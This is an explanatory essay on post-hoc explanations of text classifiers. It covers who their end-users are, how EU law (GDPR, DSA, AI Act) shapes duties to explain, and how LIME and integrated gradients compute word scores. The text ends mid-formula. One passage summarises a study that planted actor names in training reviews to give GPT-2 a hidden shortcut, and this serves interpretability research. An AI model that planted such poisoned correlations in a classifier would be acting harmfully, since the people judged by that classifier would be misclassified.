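# What post-hoc explanations of text classifiers are meant to convey to end-users

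## What is a post-hoc explanation of a text classifier, and who are its end-users?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Classifiers are used to filter spam, rate how toxic a forum comment is, sort film reviews into positive and negative, and screen job applicants' CVs. The output usually comes with a score between 0 and 1, which is roughly the program's estimate of the probability that the category applies. A post-hoc explanation is an account of such an output that a separate procedure produces after the classifier has been trained. For text, it mostly consists of highlighted words, with stronger colour on the words to which the procedure attributes more of the score. Its possible readers range from the engineer who built the classifier to the person whose comment was removed because of it, and they do not all need the same thing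 from it.

### From text to score

Before a classifier processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The classifier runs these numbers through a long series of calculations to produce a score for each category. The constants in those calculations, called weights, are set during training. People label many texts (for example, as "spam" or "not spam"), and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the scores fit the labels.

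*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods, illustrates a classifier's output with lines from film reviews. The example classifier correctly labels "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" as positive, with a score of 0.91, and "we never feel anything for these characters" as negative, with a score of 0.95. It misclassifies "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", a negative line to which it gives a score of only 0.18 for negative. The word "handsome" may have caused the error, or "suspense" may have appeared mostly in good reviews in the training data. Post-hoc explanations are meant to address this sort of question, which the score alone doesn't answer.

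In 2026 developers build text classifiers in two main ways. They fine-tune a fairly small language model, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task, or they prompt a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, to name the category. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared the two approaches on four standard English test sets for sentiment and topic. The small models were competitive with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and often outperformed them, at between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost and waiting time. Newer large models may have changed the accuracy comparison, but cost still matters to a platform that has to check millions of comments a day.

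Some systems combine the two. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a small trained model sorts survey answers into topics and passes those on which its confidence is below 0.5 to GPT-3.5, an older large model. This cost 4.4% as much as sending every answer to the large model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a similar setup inside the company, where small, fast classifiers pick out content for a larger model to review. The announcement also points to a difference that matters for explanation. A classifier trained on examples has no access to the written policy that the labellers followed, and training fits it to whatever happens to separate the texts labelled unsafe from the rest. A prompted model has the policy in its input and can write out a line of reasoning along with its answer. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples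 can be more accurate.

Even so, text classification is shifting towards prompting. Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's unit Jigsaw, has been a standard tool for years. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 241 research papers that used or examined it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December 2026 because demand for a standalone tool has fallen. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes forum software, site owners who relied on Perspective are advised to switch to general language models.

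Explanations that score words fit trained classifiers best because they track how the output score changes, and some also need access to the model's internal calculations. A company that runs its own fine-tuned model has access to both the scores and the calculations. A customer of a large model's online service often gets only a label, or a likelihood figure that, as Valdes Gonzalez notes, is not comparable between providers.

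### Why the weights do not show the reasons

Being able to look at every weight in a model helps its owner less than one might expect. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, put modern neural networks at hundreds of layers and millions of weights. That figure is now modest, since the larger of OpenAI's two safeguard models has 117 billion weights. No single weight stands for a word or a rule. Madsen and colleagues remark that "simply print all weights" would count as the least abstract possible explanation of the whole model. The problem isn't limited to neural networks. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, point out that even in a model where each word has its own weight, nobody could take in the hundreds or thousands of words that contribute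 to an output.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) gives an example of what can go unnoticed inside a classifier. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They planted the names of two actors in 0.3% of the training reviews, one only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. This created a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. The model learned this correlation. It labelled 84% of positive reviews correctly when they named their original actor, but only 54% when the researchers swapped in the actor from the negative reviews. The opposite swap cut accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%.

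To find where in the model this happened, the researchers ran it on pairs of reviews that differed only in the name, copied internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time, and observed how the output changed. They found a few components in the late layers that pushed the output towards a label based on the name. Copying the values along the route through these components reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. So specialists recovered only part of the mechanism, even with a small model, a planted cause and full access.

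### Explanations after the fact, and models that need none

One response is to avoid opaque models and use one that is interpretable by design, such as a short decision tree or a list of twenty words with a weight for each, which is simple enough for a person to follow. A post-hoc method leaves the opaque model unchanged and adds a separate explanation. Madsen and colleagues point out that the model then loses no accuracy, and that an organisation can produce an explanation long after a decision was made, for instance when the decision ends up in court. The standing criticism is that the explanation may be false.

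*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that the claim that a model is interpretable by design needs checking like any other. Its example is attention, a component of many language models that assigns weights to input tokens. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on whether they reflected how the model reached its output.

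Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation explains a single output, such as one comment's toxicity score of 0.9, while a global explanation describes what the classifier reacts to in general. Neither can replace the other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, a word that matters a great deal to the model overall may play no part in a particular case, and vice versa. A person whose comment a forum has removed will usually want a local explanation first. LIME and integrated gradients, the two methods that come up most often for text, are both local.

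### What a reader sees

Both methods produce feature attributions, which assign each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. For a text of *n* tokens, the explanation is a list of *n* numbers, (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ). A token's number is positive if the token pushed the score towards the category in question and negative if it pushed the score away. LIME computes these numbers by testing altered copies of the text, and integrated gradients computes them by tracking how the score changes as the input goes from "empty" to the real text.

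Few readers see the raw list. Ribeiro and colleagues show a typical display for a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". A bar chart next to the post shows the handful of words with the largest numbers, and the same words are coloured in the text, green where they count towards Christianity and magenta where they count towards Atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of posts it had not been trained on, but the coloured words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the Atheism group. Anyone who knows what the two categories mean can see that something is wrong without knowing any machine learning, and cases like this account for much of the appeal of highlights.

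A highlight also cannot show that two words mattered only in combination, because it gives each word a single number. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes a fact-checking model for which the name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence. Some methods score pairs of words or phrases, but a single score for each token remains the most common form.

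An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the output, which for coloured words means that the colours are on the right words. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and so loses something. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Readers can judge plausibility by looking at the explanation, but they cannot judge faithfulness that way, because if they understood the model well enough to check, they would not need the explanation.

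An explanation can convince a reader and still be wrong about the model. Suppose a reviewer writes that she sat down excited and dozed off at once, and the film-review classifier outputs "negative" only because of the actor she names. Highlighting "dozed off" would satisfy almost anyone, but it would misrepresent why the model gave that output. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that in legal settings, such an explanation can make an arbitrary or biased result look like the product of principled reasoning.

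### Who the readers are

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition of explainability, arguing that what makes something clear depends on who is asking. Explanations of a toxicity filter on a large forum, for example, have at least four kinds of reader.

The engineer wants to know whether the model has learned something silly, and can retrain it if so. The moderator is a decision-maker, a person who acts on the classifier's output. She must decide whether to remove a flagged comment, and an explanation should help her tell when to follow the classifier and when to overrule it. The person who wrote the comment is the affected person. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes people in that position as wanting an explanation so that they can seek recourse or contest the outcome. A regulator may never look at an individual comment and may care only about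 whether the company gives its users reasons and whether those reasons are true.

The affected person is in the weakest position of the four. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes patients, loan applicants and job seekers as the easiest to mislead, because they can neither debug the system nor check its output against expert knowledge. Designers can also easily forget them. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) observes that designing the explanation of a hospital alert around the clinician's needs seems natural but risks leaving out the patient. Sometimes the exclusion is deliberate, as in the model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, which reserves the model's raw written reasoning for developers and safety practitioners and advises against showing it to general users.

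Papers apply the term "end user" to people in different groups among these. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, an interview study which found that explanations mostly served engineers, define the end user as anyone who consumes a model's output or makes a decision based on it, which includes the moderator. But the same paper classes content moderators and loan officers as "domain experts", and its abstract refers to "end users affected by the model", which seems to describe the author of the comment instead. For Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, end users are "clinicians, loan officers, or other domain experts". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, hoped to help "an end user" understand a prediction, and the person in their example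 is a doctor. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): An Engineering Perspective* (2021) uses the term for someone who asks "Can I challenge the decision?" *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) cites a scheme that counts even AI experts as one type of end user.

In the broadest workable sense, an end-user is anyone outside the development team who receives the classifier's output or is affected by it. This includes both decision-makers and affected people, many but not all of whom are lay readers, meaning people without training in machine learning. A claim about "end users" may concern only some of these groups, so it helps to check which ones each time. One organisation in the study by Bhatt and colleagues used integrated gradients to flag malicious reviews, and its method could show the hired moderators which word had weighed most. It did not yet show explanations to the people it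 called end users, but hoped to eventually.

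## What are these explanations supposed to tell people?

The designers of LIME and integrated gradients described what they hoped explanations would do for people. Other researchers have since added purposes, and European law now gives some affected people a right to an explanation and sets conditions for its content. A list of scored words can serve one of these purposes well but barely serve another.

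### What the designers had in mind

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people will not use a model they distrust, and they distinguish two kinds of trust. Trusting a prediction means being willing to act on it, as when a doctor treats a patient for flu because a program suggested it. Trusting a model means expecting it to behave sensibly once it is in use, which concerns whoever decides whether to deploy it. They offer the doctor an explanation of the single prediction, and the person deciding on deployment a small set of explained predictions, which an algorithm picks to cover the words that matter most across many texts.

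In the flu example, the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare this with her medical knowledge and accept or reject the suggested diagnosis. The explanation helps her judge for herself, and it does so equally well when she rejects the diagnosis. But Ribeiro and colleagues also describe explaining as important for "getting humans to trust and use machine learning effectively", and they cite a finding that explanations made people more willing to accept film recommendations. Greater acceptance may suit a film service, but a doctor is worse off if explanations raise her trust in wrong suggestions as much as in right ones.

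Their tests with human participants covered only trust in a model. They recruited people without machine learning expertise on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them explanations from two versions of the newsgroup classifier. The original relied on words like "Posting" and scored 94% on newsgroup posts but only 57.3% on web pages about religion that the researchers gathered separately. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Participants were good at picking the cleaned version, although anyone choosing by accuracy on newsgroup posts would have picked the original. In a further test, participants marked words that the classifier should ignore, and retraining without those words improved it.

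Choosing between models and cleaning their inputs are developers' tasks, even when lay people do them. To study trust in a single prediction, which is what a doctor has to judge, Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated users. A program labeled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy and rejected any prediction that, according to the explanation, would change if those words were removed. Nobody had to decide whether to act on a prediction that affected a real person.

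Sundararajan and colleagues list more uses for integrated gradients and give an application for each. For debugging, they examined a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a target such as a protein. Atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which the researchers traced to a flaw in the network's design. For extracting rules, they used a text classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. High scores on "how many" confirmed a known rule for numerical answers, and high scores on "total number" suggested a new one. The scores also showed that the classifier treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

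As an example of helping an end user, Sundararajan and colleagues describe a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Specialists might use the scores to build trust in the network, settle borderline grades and decide on further tests, but the paper reports no trial in which they did so. Sundararajan and colleagues also say that their work does not address how parts of the input interact, or "the logic employed by the network", which limits what any reader can learn from the scores. An engineer can learn from a high score on "how many" that the phrase counted towards the output, but not what the network did with it.

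### Four purposes

Adadi and Berrada (2018) give four reasons for wanting explanations in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, a widely used survey of the field. The first is to justify a particular output, especially an unexpected one, so that an organisation can defend it as fair. The second is to control the model by spotting errors and weaknesses before they do harm. The third is to improve the model by finding out why it goes wrong. The fourth is to discover something new about the subject from patterns that the model has picked up and people had missed.

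Most of the uses above fit this scheme. The molecule network is an example of control, deleting bad words is an improvement, and the "total number" rule is a small discovery. The doctor with the flu suggestion fits less well. Her case could count as justification, but she does not yet know whether the output is justified, and a tool built to defend outputs would serve her badly.

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, the philosopher Zerilli describes the aim in a way that suits end-users better. He holds that most research on explanation is about letting interested parties assess whether an automated decision is justified, with control and improvement as secondary aims. Such an assessment can find that the decision is not justified. His ranking describes researchers' aims, and practitioners' priorities differ, since the engineers whom Bhatt and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted to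 debug their models.

### Explanation and justification

People who ask for an explanation of an output may want to know why the model produced it or why it is right. The first question is about cause, and the answer identifies which features of the text, given the model's weights, produced the score. The second calls for a justification, which consists of a rule or standard and the facts that bring the text under it. A justification can be good even if it played no part in producing the output, and whether a causal explanation is true doesn't depend on whether the output was correct.

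The difference between explaining an output and justifying it is easiest to see when the classifier errs. If the word "handsome" led the film-review classifier to misclassify a negative line about a suspense drama, pointing to the word explains the output, but nothing can honestly justify it because it is wrong. The difference is harder to notice when the output is correct, because readers can supply a justification themselves and assume that it also explains the output.

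Research on text classifiers often conflates what caused a prediction with what would justify it. In *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) define explainability in causal terms, as revealing the inner workings behind a prediction. They then describe rationales, which many methods return, as text snippets that "justify or warrant" the category. They suggest that the people who label texts for a benchmark should also mark the words that justify the label, so that researchers can measure how far a classifier's rationales overlap with the human ones. As Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge, such measures test plausibility, and a classifier could score well on them without having used the words in its rationales to make the prediction.

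In *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022) say that people want faithful explanations to verify that a model is correct, and plausible ones to satisfy end users. They add that post-hoc methods may be better for "impressing end-users" than a faithful explanation that nobody can follow, such as a path through fifteen successive branches of a decision tree. They have a point, since a lay reader gains nothing from fifteen conditions, but that is a reason to shorten the explanation, and a short one can still be faithful. If only engineers get faithful explanations, then end users, who are the least able to check an explanation, get ones chosen to please them.

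### One removed comment, three readers

Suppose a town's online forum bans threats. Its classifier, trained on past moderation decisions, scores each comment, and the forum takes down anything above 0.8 until a moderator reviews it. A user writes, "Karim should watch his back when he leaves the council meeting." The comment scores 0.91, mostly because of the name, since most older comments that mentioned a Karim were abusive and moderators had removed them. The harmless comment "Karim's bakery reopens on Thursday" scores 0.85.

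The moderator has to decide whether the comment stays down. It should, because telling someone to watch his back is a threat and the forum bans threats. She can give that justification without knowing anything about the classifier. An accurate highlight would colour "Karim". If she mistook the highlight for the reason to remove the comment, she would find that reason absurd and might restore a threat. If she read it correctly, she would give the score little weight and judge the comment by reading it.

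The engineer already knows that the forum bans threats, so the moderator's justification doesn't help him. He needs to know what caused the classifier's decision, even though it happened to be right about the threat. The coloured name suggests a possible cause, which he can test by swapping in other names and comparing the scores. The comment about the bakery shows him the consequences of the fault.

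The comment's author wants to know which rule he broke and with which words, whether a person or a program decided, and how he can object. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts the questions of system builders, such as "Is the system working as intended?", with those of people subject to a decision, such as "Am I being treated fairly?" and "What could I do differently to get a favourable outcome next time?" The author can learn from a justification what to change, but not whether the forum treats him fairly, because that depends on what the classifier reacts to. If the same threat against someone named Peter scores 0.6 and stays online, he has a grievance even though the forum was right to remove his comment. The causal answer also has a drawback, since he would learn from it to leave out the name and keep the threat.

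### What European law requires

European law contains several duties to explain, and they do not all require the same information. The oldest is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about automated decision-making, whether they collected the data from those people or from elsewhere. Article 15 lets people ask for this information. All three require "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing for the person.

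The duty applies at least to the decisions that Article 22 covers, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Recital 71 of the GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement as examples, so a classifier that rejects CVs on its own is a clear case. A ban from a platform through which someone earns a living might also qualify, but the removal of one comment from a town forum probably would not. Article 22 can still apply when a person is involved at the end. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score.

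The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but not in the articles, which left doubt about whether anyone had a right to one. The Court of Justice of the European Union removed much of that doubt in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing. A court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what more the agency had to tell her.

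The Court first compared the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" lean towards "useful", the Polish and Spanish ones towards "important", and the English and German ones can also mean "intelligible". The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be useful, important and intelligible. It also read "logic" broadly, drawing on the Czech and Polish versions, whose terms translate as "procedure" and "principles". It concluded that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result in their own case. The explanation is meant to let them exercise their Article 22 rights to state their view and contest the decision.

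The explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither sending a formula or an algorithm nor describing every step in detail meets this standard. The organisation must give an explanation even when the process is complex. The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which does not bind the Court, describes the general requirement as helping people understand which of their data the organisation used and how.

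The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be causal. Sensible reasons for refusing CK credit would not satisfy the duty if the agency's system had refused her on other grounds. The ruling does less to help her check the explanation she receives. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value it assigned to each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could test whether the account was consistent. The Court did not require this full set of disclosures. If an organisation claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

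For the person whose comment was removed, the more relevant duty is Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other hosts, which has applied to hosting services generally since February 2024. A host that removes a user's content, reduces its visibility or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks the host's terms must send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. Exceptions include deceptive bulk advertising, so the duty often won't apply to spam filtering. In the statement, the host must name the legal or contractual ground, explain why the content falls under it, and set out the facts and circumstances behind the decision. The host must also say whether automated tools were used to find the content or make the decision, and tell the user how to seek redress.

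Most of this is a demand for justification. The forum can tell the author that his comment broke the rule against threats, quote "watch his back", and disclose that a classifier flagged it. It isn't clear that the forum must also say that the classifier reacted to a name. The duty to give the facts behind the decision might require this if no person reviewed the comment, because the forum then relied only on the score. If a moderator read the comment and agreed, the decision rests on her reasons, and the classifier only brought the comment to her attention.

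Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lets a person significantly affected by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The organisation that uses the system must provide these explanations. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. It applies only to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment but not ordinary comment moderation, and only where EU law does not already provide the right.

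The timing of Article 86 is awkward because it applies before the rules that classify systems as high-risk. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The amended text in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk, but not the chapter that contains Article 86. For the uses in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas confirms in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that this includes employment.

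In December 2026 the right formally applies, but the rules that determine which systems it covers do not. A rejected applicant could argue that it is enough that Annex III already names recruitment. An employer would reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, and the employer seems to have the better argument. Even after December 2027, the amended text exempts operators of high-risk systems that were already on the market before that date unless the design changes significantly afterwards, with a deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A company that keeps its old CV classifier may not have to provide explanations under the Act for years, though it could still have to under the GDPR.

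### Would a list of scored words be enough?

A list of scored words would not be enough under the Digital Services Act, because it doesn't show which rule the comment breaks or why. A host could use highlights to quote the offending passage, but the forum would then be sending the author his comment with "Karim" highlighted, which would confuse him and embarrass the forum.

Article 86 of the AI Act also requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure, which a list of highlighted words cannot provide. Suppose an applicant's CV scores 0.42. Highlights might show her that "career break" lowered the score, but they would not show that the employer rejected everyone under 0.5 or that a recruiter only glanced at the result. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026)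 that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The highlights could help the applicant do that if they came with the cut-off and an account of who decided.

A word list comes closest to meeting the GDPR's requirements. It is short, most people can read it, and it identifies the parts of the applicant's data that counted, which is more than CK learned from "equal weighting". The employer would have to add a description of the procedure. It is harder to provide the explanation the Court suggested, which is how far different data would have changed the result. Readers can't safely infer this from the scores, because the word at the top of the list may not have decided the result.

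An example from Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni shows why that can fail. Their classifier gives exact scores because it simply adds up the values of the patterns it detects in a text. In "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant", the positive word "better" contributes 1.2 and "hot sausages" 0.5. The word "nothing" contributes −0.4, and "nothing" followed by a positive word a further −0.9. With a constant of −0.1, the total is 0.3, which the classifier converts into a probability of 0.57 that the review is positive. A review is classified as positive if this probability is at least 0.5.

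"Better" has the highest value, so it comes first in the list. But removing it would also remove the −0.9 that depended on it, leaving a total of 0 and a probability of exactly 0.5, which still counts as positive. Removing "hot sausages" would leave a total of −0.2 and a probability of 0.45, changing the label to negative. A reviewer who wants to know what would have changed the label therefore needs to be told about "hot sausages".

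LIME might rank these words differently, but it averages over many altered copies and does not report the effect of one particular change. Its explanations use a simple model to stand in for a complex one. According to *Annexe 3* from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, such stand-ins are good for diagnosing and improving a complex model but often fail to capture interactions among its inputs. An organisation that wants to tell an applicant what would have changed her result can instead alter her CV, run the classifier again and report what happened.

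Whatever its form, the explanation also has to describe what the system "actually applied", so one that highlights the wrong words fails, however clear it is. CK had a sign that something was wrong, because the agency had sent her a very good score and the phone operator had turned her down for a bad one. An applicant who sees "career break" coloured red has no second result to compare it with.

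## What do LIME and integrated gradients compute?

LIME and integrated gradients both compare a text's score with the classifier's scores for versions of the text in which words are missing or only partly present. They use different versions and average over them differently, so they can give the same word different numbers. For example, suppose a sentiment classifier gives the film review "not bad" a positive score of 0.9, "not" alone 0.3, "bad" alone 0.1 and an empty text 0.5. Each word alone lowers the score from 0.5, but together they raise it.

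The simplest way to score a word is to delete it and run the classifier again. Without "not", the score falls by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Without "bad", it falls by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Both numbers are correct, but they add up to 1.4, which is more than the whole score. Deleting either word breaks up the phrase, so each word gets credit for the phrase's whole effect. Deletion can also give too little credit. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", removing one of them may hardly change the score, so neither word seems to matter. LIME and integrated gradients are meant to avoid these problems by using more versions of the text, not just those with a single word missing.

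### LIME: fitting a simple formula to altered copies

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) represents each copy of the text as a list, with a 1 for each word that is present and a 0 for each word that is absent. "Not bad" is (1, 1) and "bad" alone is (0, 1). The classifier may process the text in a far more complicated form, but the explanation refers only to presence and absence. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard software does this. A word that occurs ten times has one entry in the list, and removing it deletes all ten occurrences. By default, the software makes 5,000 copies, randomly choosing how many words to remove from each and then which ones.

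LIME then runs the classifier on every copy and looks for a simple formula that roughly reproduces the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues write this search as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here *f* is the classifier, *x* is the text and *g* is a candidate formula from a family *G* of simple models. *L* measures how badly *g* reproduces the classifier's scores in the neighbourhood of *x*, πₓ defines that neighbourhood, and Ω penalises complexity. For text, *G* contains linear formulas, which add up one number for each word present. Ω is infinite for a formula with more than *K* words and zero otherwise. LIME therefore returns the best-fitting formula with at most *K* words, and the numbers in that formula are the explanation.

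"Best-fitting" means having the smallest weighted squared loss:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all copies. *z* is the altered text and *z*′ its list of ones and zeros. For each copy, LIME squares the difference between the classifier's score and the formula's, then multiplies it by a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. An exponential kernel sets this weight:

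πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

*D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and for text LIME uses cosine distance. The kernel width σ sets how fast the weight falls from 1 for the unchanged text towards 0 as *D* grows. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that in the standard software, the weight depends only on how many of the text's distinct words are missing. LIME therefore treats "not" and "bad" as equally close to "not bad", although only "bad" reverses its meaning.

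For the example, the formula is a constant, plus one number if "not" is present, plus another if "bad" is present. If all four versions have equal weight, the best number for each word is the average score of the versions with the word minus the average score of those without it:

"not": (0.9 + 0.3)/2 − (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3

"bad": (0.9 + 0.1)/2 − (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1

Now suppose the weights are 1 for "not bad", 0.5 for each single word and 0.1 for the empty text. The best formula then has a constant of −0.167 and assigns 0.6 to "not" and 0.4 to "bad". The check is in the table.

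| Version | Score | Weight | Formula gives | Error | Weight × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.433 | −0.133 | −0.067 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.233 | −0.133 | −0.067 |
| empty | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.167 | 0.667 | 0.067 |

The last column adds up to zero over all the rows, over the rows that contain "not" and over the rows that contain "bad", as a weighted least-squares fit requires. The formula gives the empty text a negative score, which is impossible for a probability. This error can be large because the empty text has so little weight in LIME's fit.

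The software's default width gives the empty text even less weight. Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives weights of 1 for the full text, 0.50 for each version with one word deleted, and 0.0003 for the empty text. If each version enters the fit once, "not" gets 0.80 and "bad" gets 0.60, the same as when deleting one word at a time. In practice, the random draw produces some versions more often than others, which acts as a further weight. So "bad" gets 0.1, 0.4 or 0.6 from the same classifier and the same text, depending on how much weight LIME gives to versions far from the original.

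Each of the three describes a different neighbourhood of the text, so none is a mistake. But Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to set the neighbourhood's width. They show a real case in which the number for the word "came" changes from negative to positive as the width grows, so a reader would see the word change colour. *Green LIME* (2025) still describes the choice of width as under discussion among researchers.

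Limiting the display to *K* words also changes the numbers. In the original method, LIME first selects *K* words using Lasso, which pushes the numbers of less useful words to zero, and then fits the formula again with only the selected words. With *K* = 1 and the weights in the table, it would keep "not" and give it 0.53 instead of 0.6, because the formula no longer has a separate term for "bad". A word missing from a LIME display may therefore still have an effect.

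According to its documentation, the LIME software also returns R², a measure of how well the formula fits, where 1 is perfect. For "not bad" this is 0.29 with equal weights, 0.74 with the weights in the table and more than 0.99 with the default weights. The first value is a useful sign that no sum of separate word effects describes this classifier well. The last is misleading because the default weights give the empty text almost no influence, which leaves the formula with three numbers to adjust and only three scores to match. It would therefore fit almost perfectly however strongly the words interacted. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest presenting such an estimate to the user, but a lay reader would need to know about the kernel to interpret it.

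LIME gives sensible results for very simple classifiers. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that if a classifier only checks whether a certain word appears, then with enough copies LIME gives that word 1 and every other word 0. If the classifier adds up a fixed value for each word, LIME's numbers are roughly proportional to those values, adjusted for each word's frequency in the text and its rarity elsewhere. They also prove that LIME's numbers converge as the number of copies grows, but the number of copies their proof requires rises steeply with the length of the text.

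Long texts can also make LIME unstable or slow. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) applied LIME to pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. With the default 5,000 altered copies, the explanation of the same report changed from one run to the next. Repeatable results required 50,000 copies, which raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. LIME needs even more computation when each copy has to go through a large language model, so Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, trained a separate model to predict the influential words without altered copies.

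Deleting words also produces text that nobody would write. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may score such fragments erratically, and LIME fits its formula to those scores. *LIME-LLM* instead uses a large language model to fill the gaps, so that every copy is fluent, and needs only 20 copies per text. The language model is instructed to keep the original category in half of the copies and to push the text towards a different one in the other half.

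This changes what the numbers mean. If the language model replaces "not" with "really", the explanation compares "not bad" with "really bad", whereas ordinary LIME would compare "not bad" with "bad". The result also depends on which replacements the language model predicts are likely to change the category. The explanation therefore partly reflects a second model, which may be acceptable in return for fluent text. Integrated gradients also requires choosing what to put in place of a missing word, though in a different form.

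### Integrated gradients: following the score from an empty input

Integrated gradients needs access to the classifier's internals. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, which can change gradually, unlike words. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one of these numbers changes slightly. The gradient at the actual text can be close to zero even for a word that matters a great deal, so it can be misleading as an explanation on its own.

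Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with a single input to show how the gradient can miss an input that matters. The network's output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is therefore zero, although the input is responsible for the whole output. Many classifiers behave like this when they are confident. Once a review is clearly positive, making "superb" slightly stronger does not change the output.

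Their method therefore starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any text, and moves to the real input in a straight line. Along the way it records the gradient. For the *i*-th number of the input, the score is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

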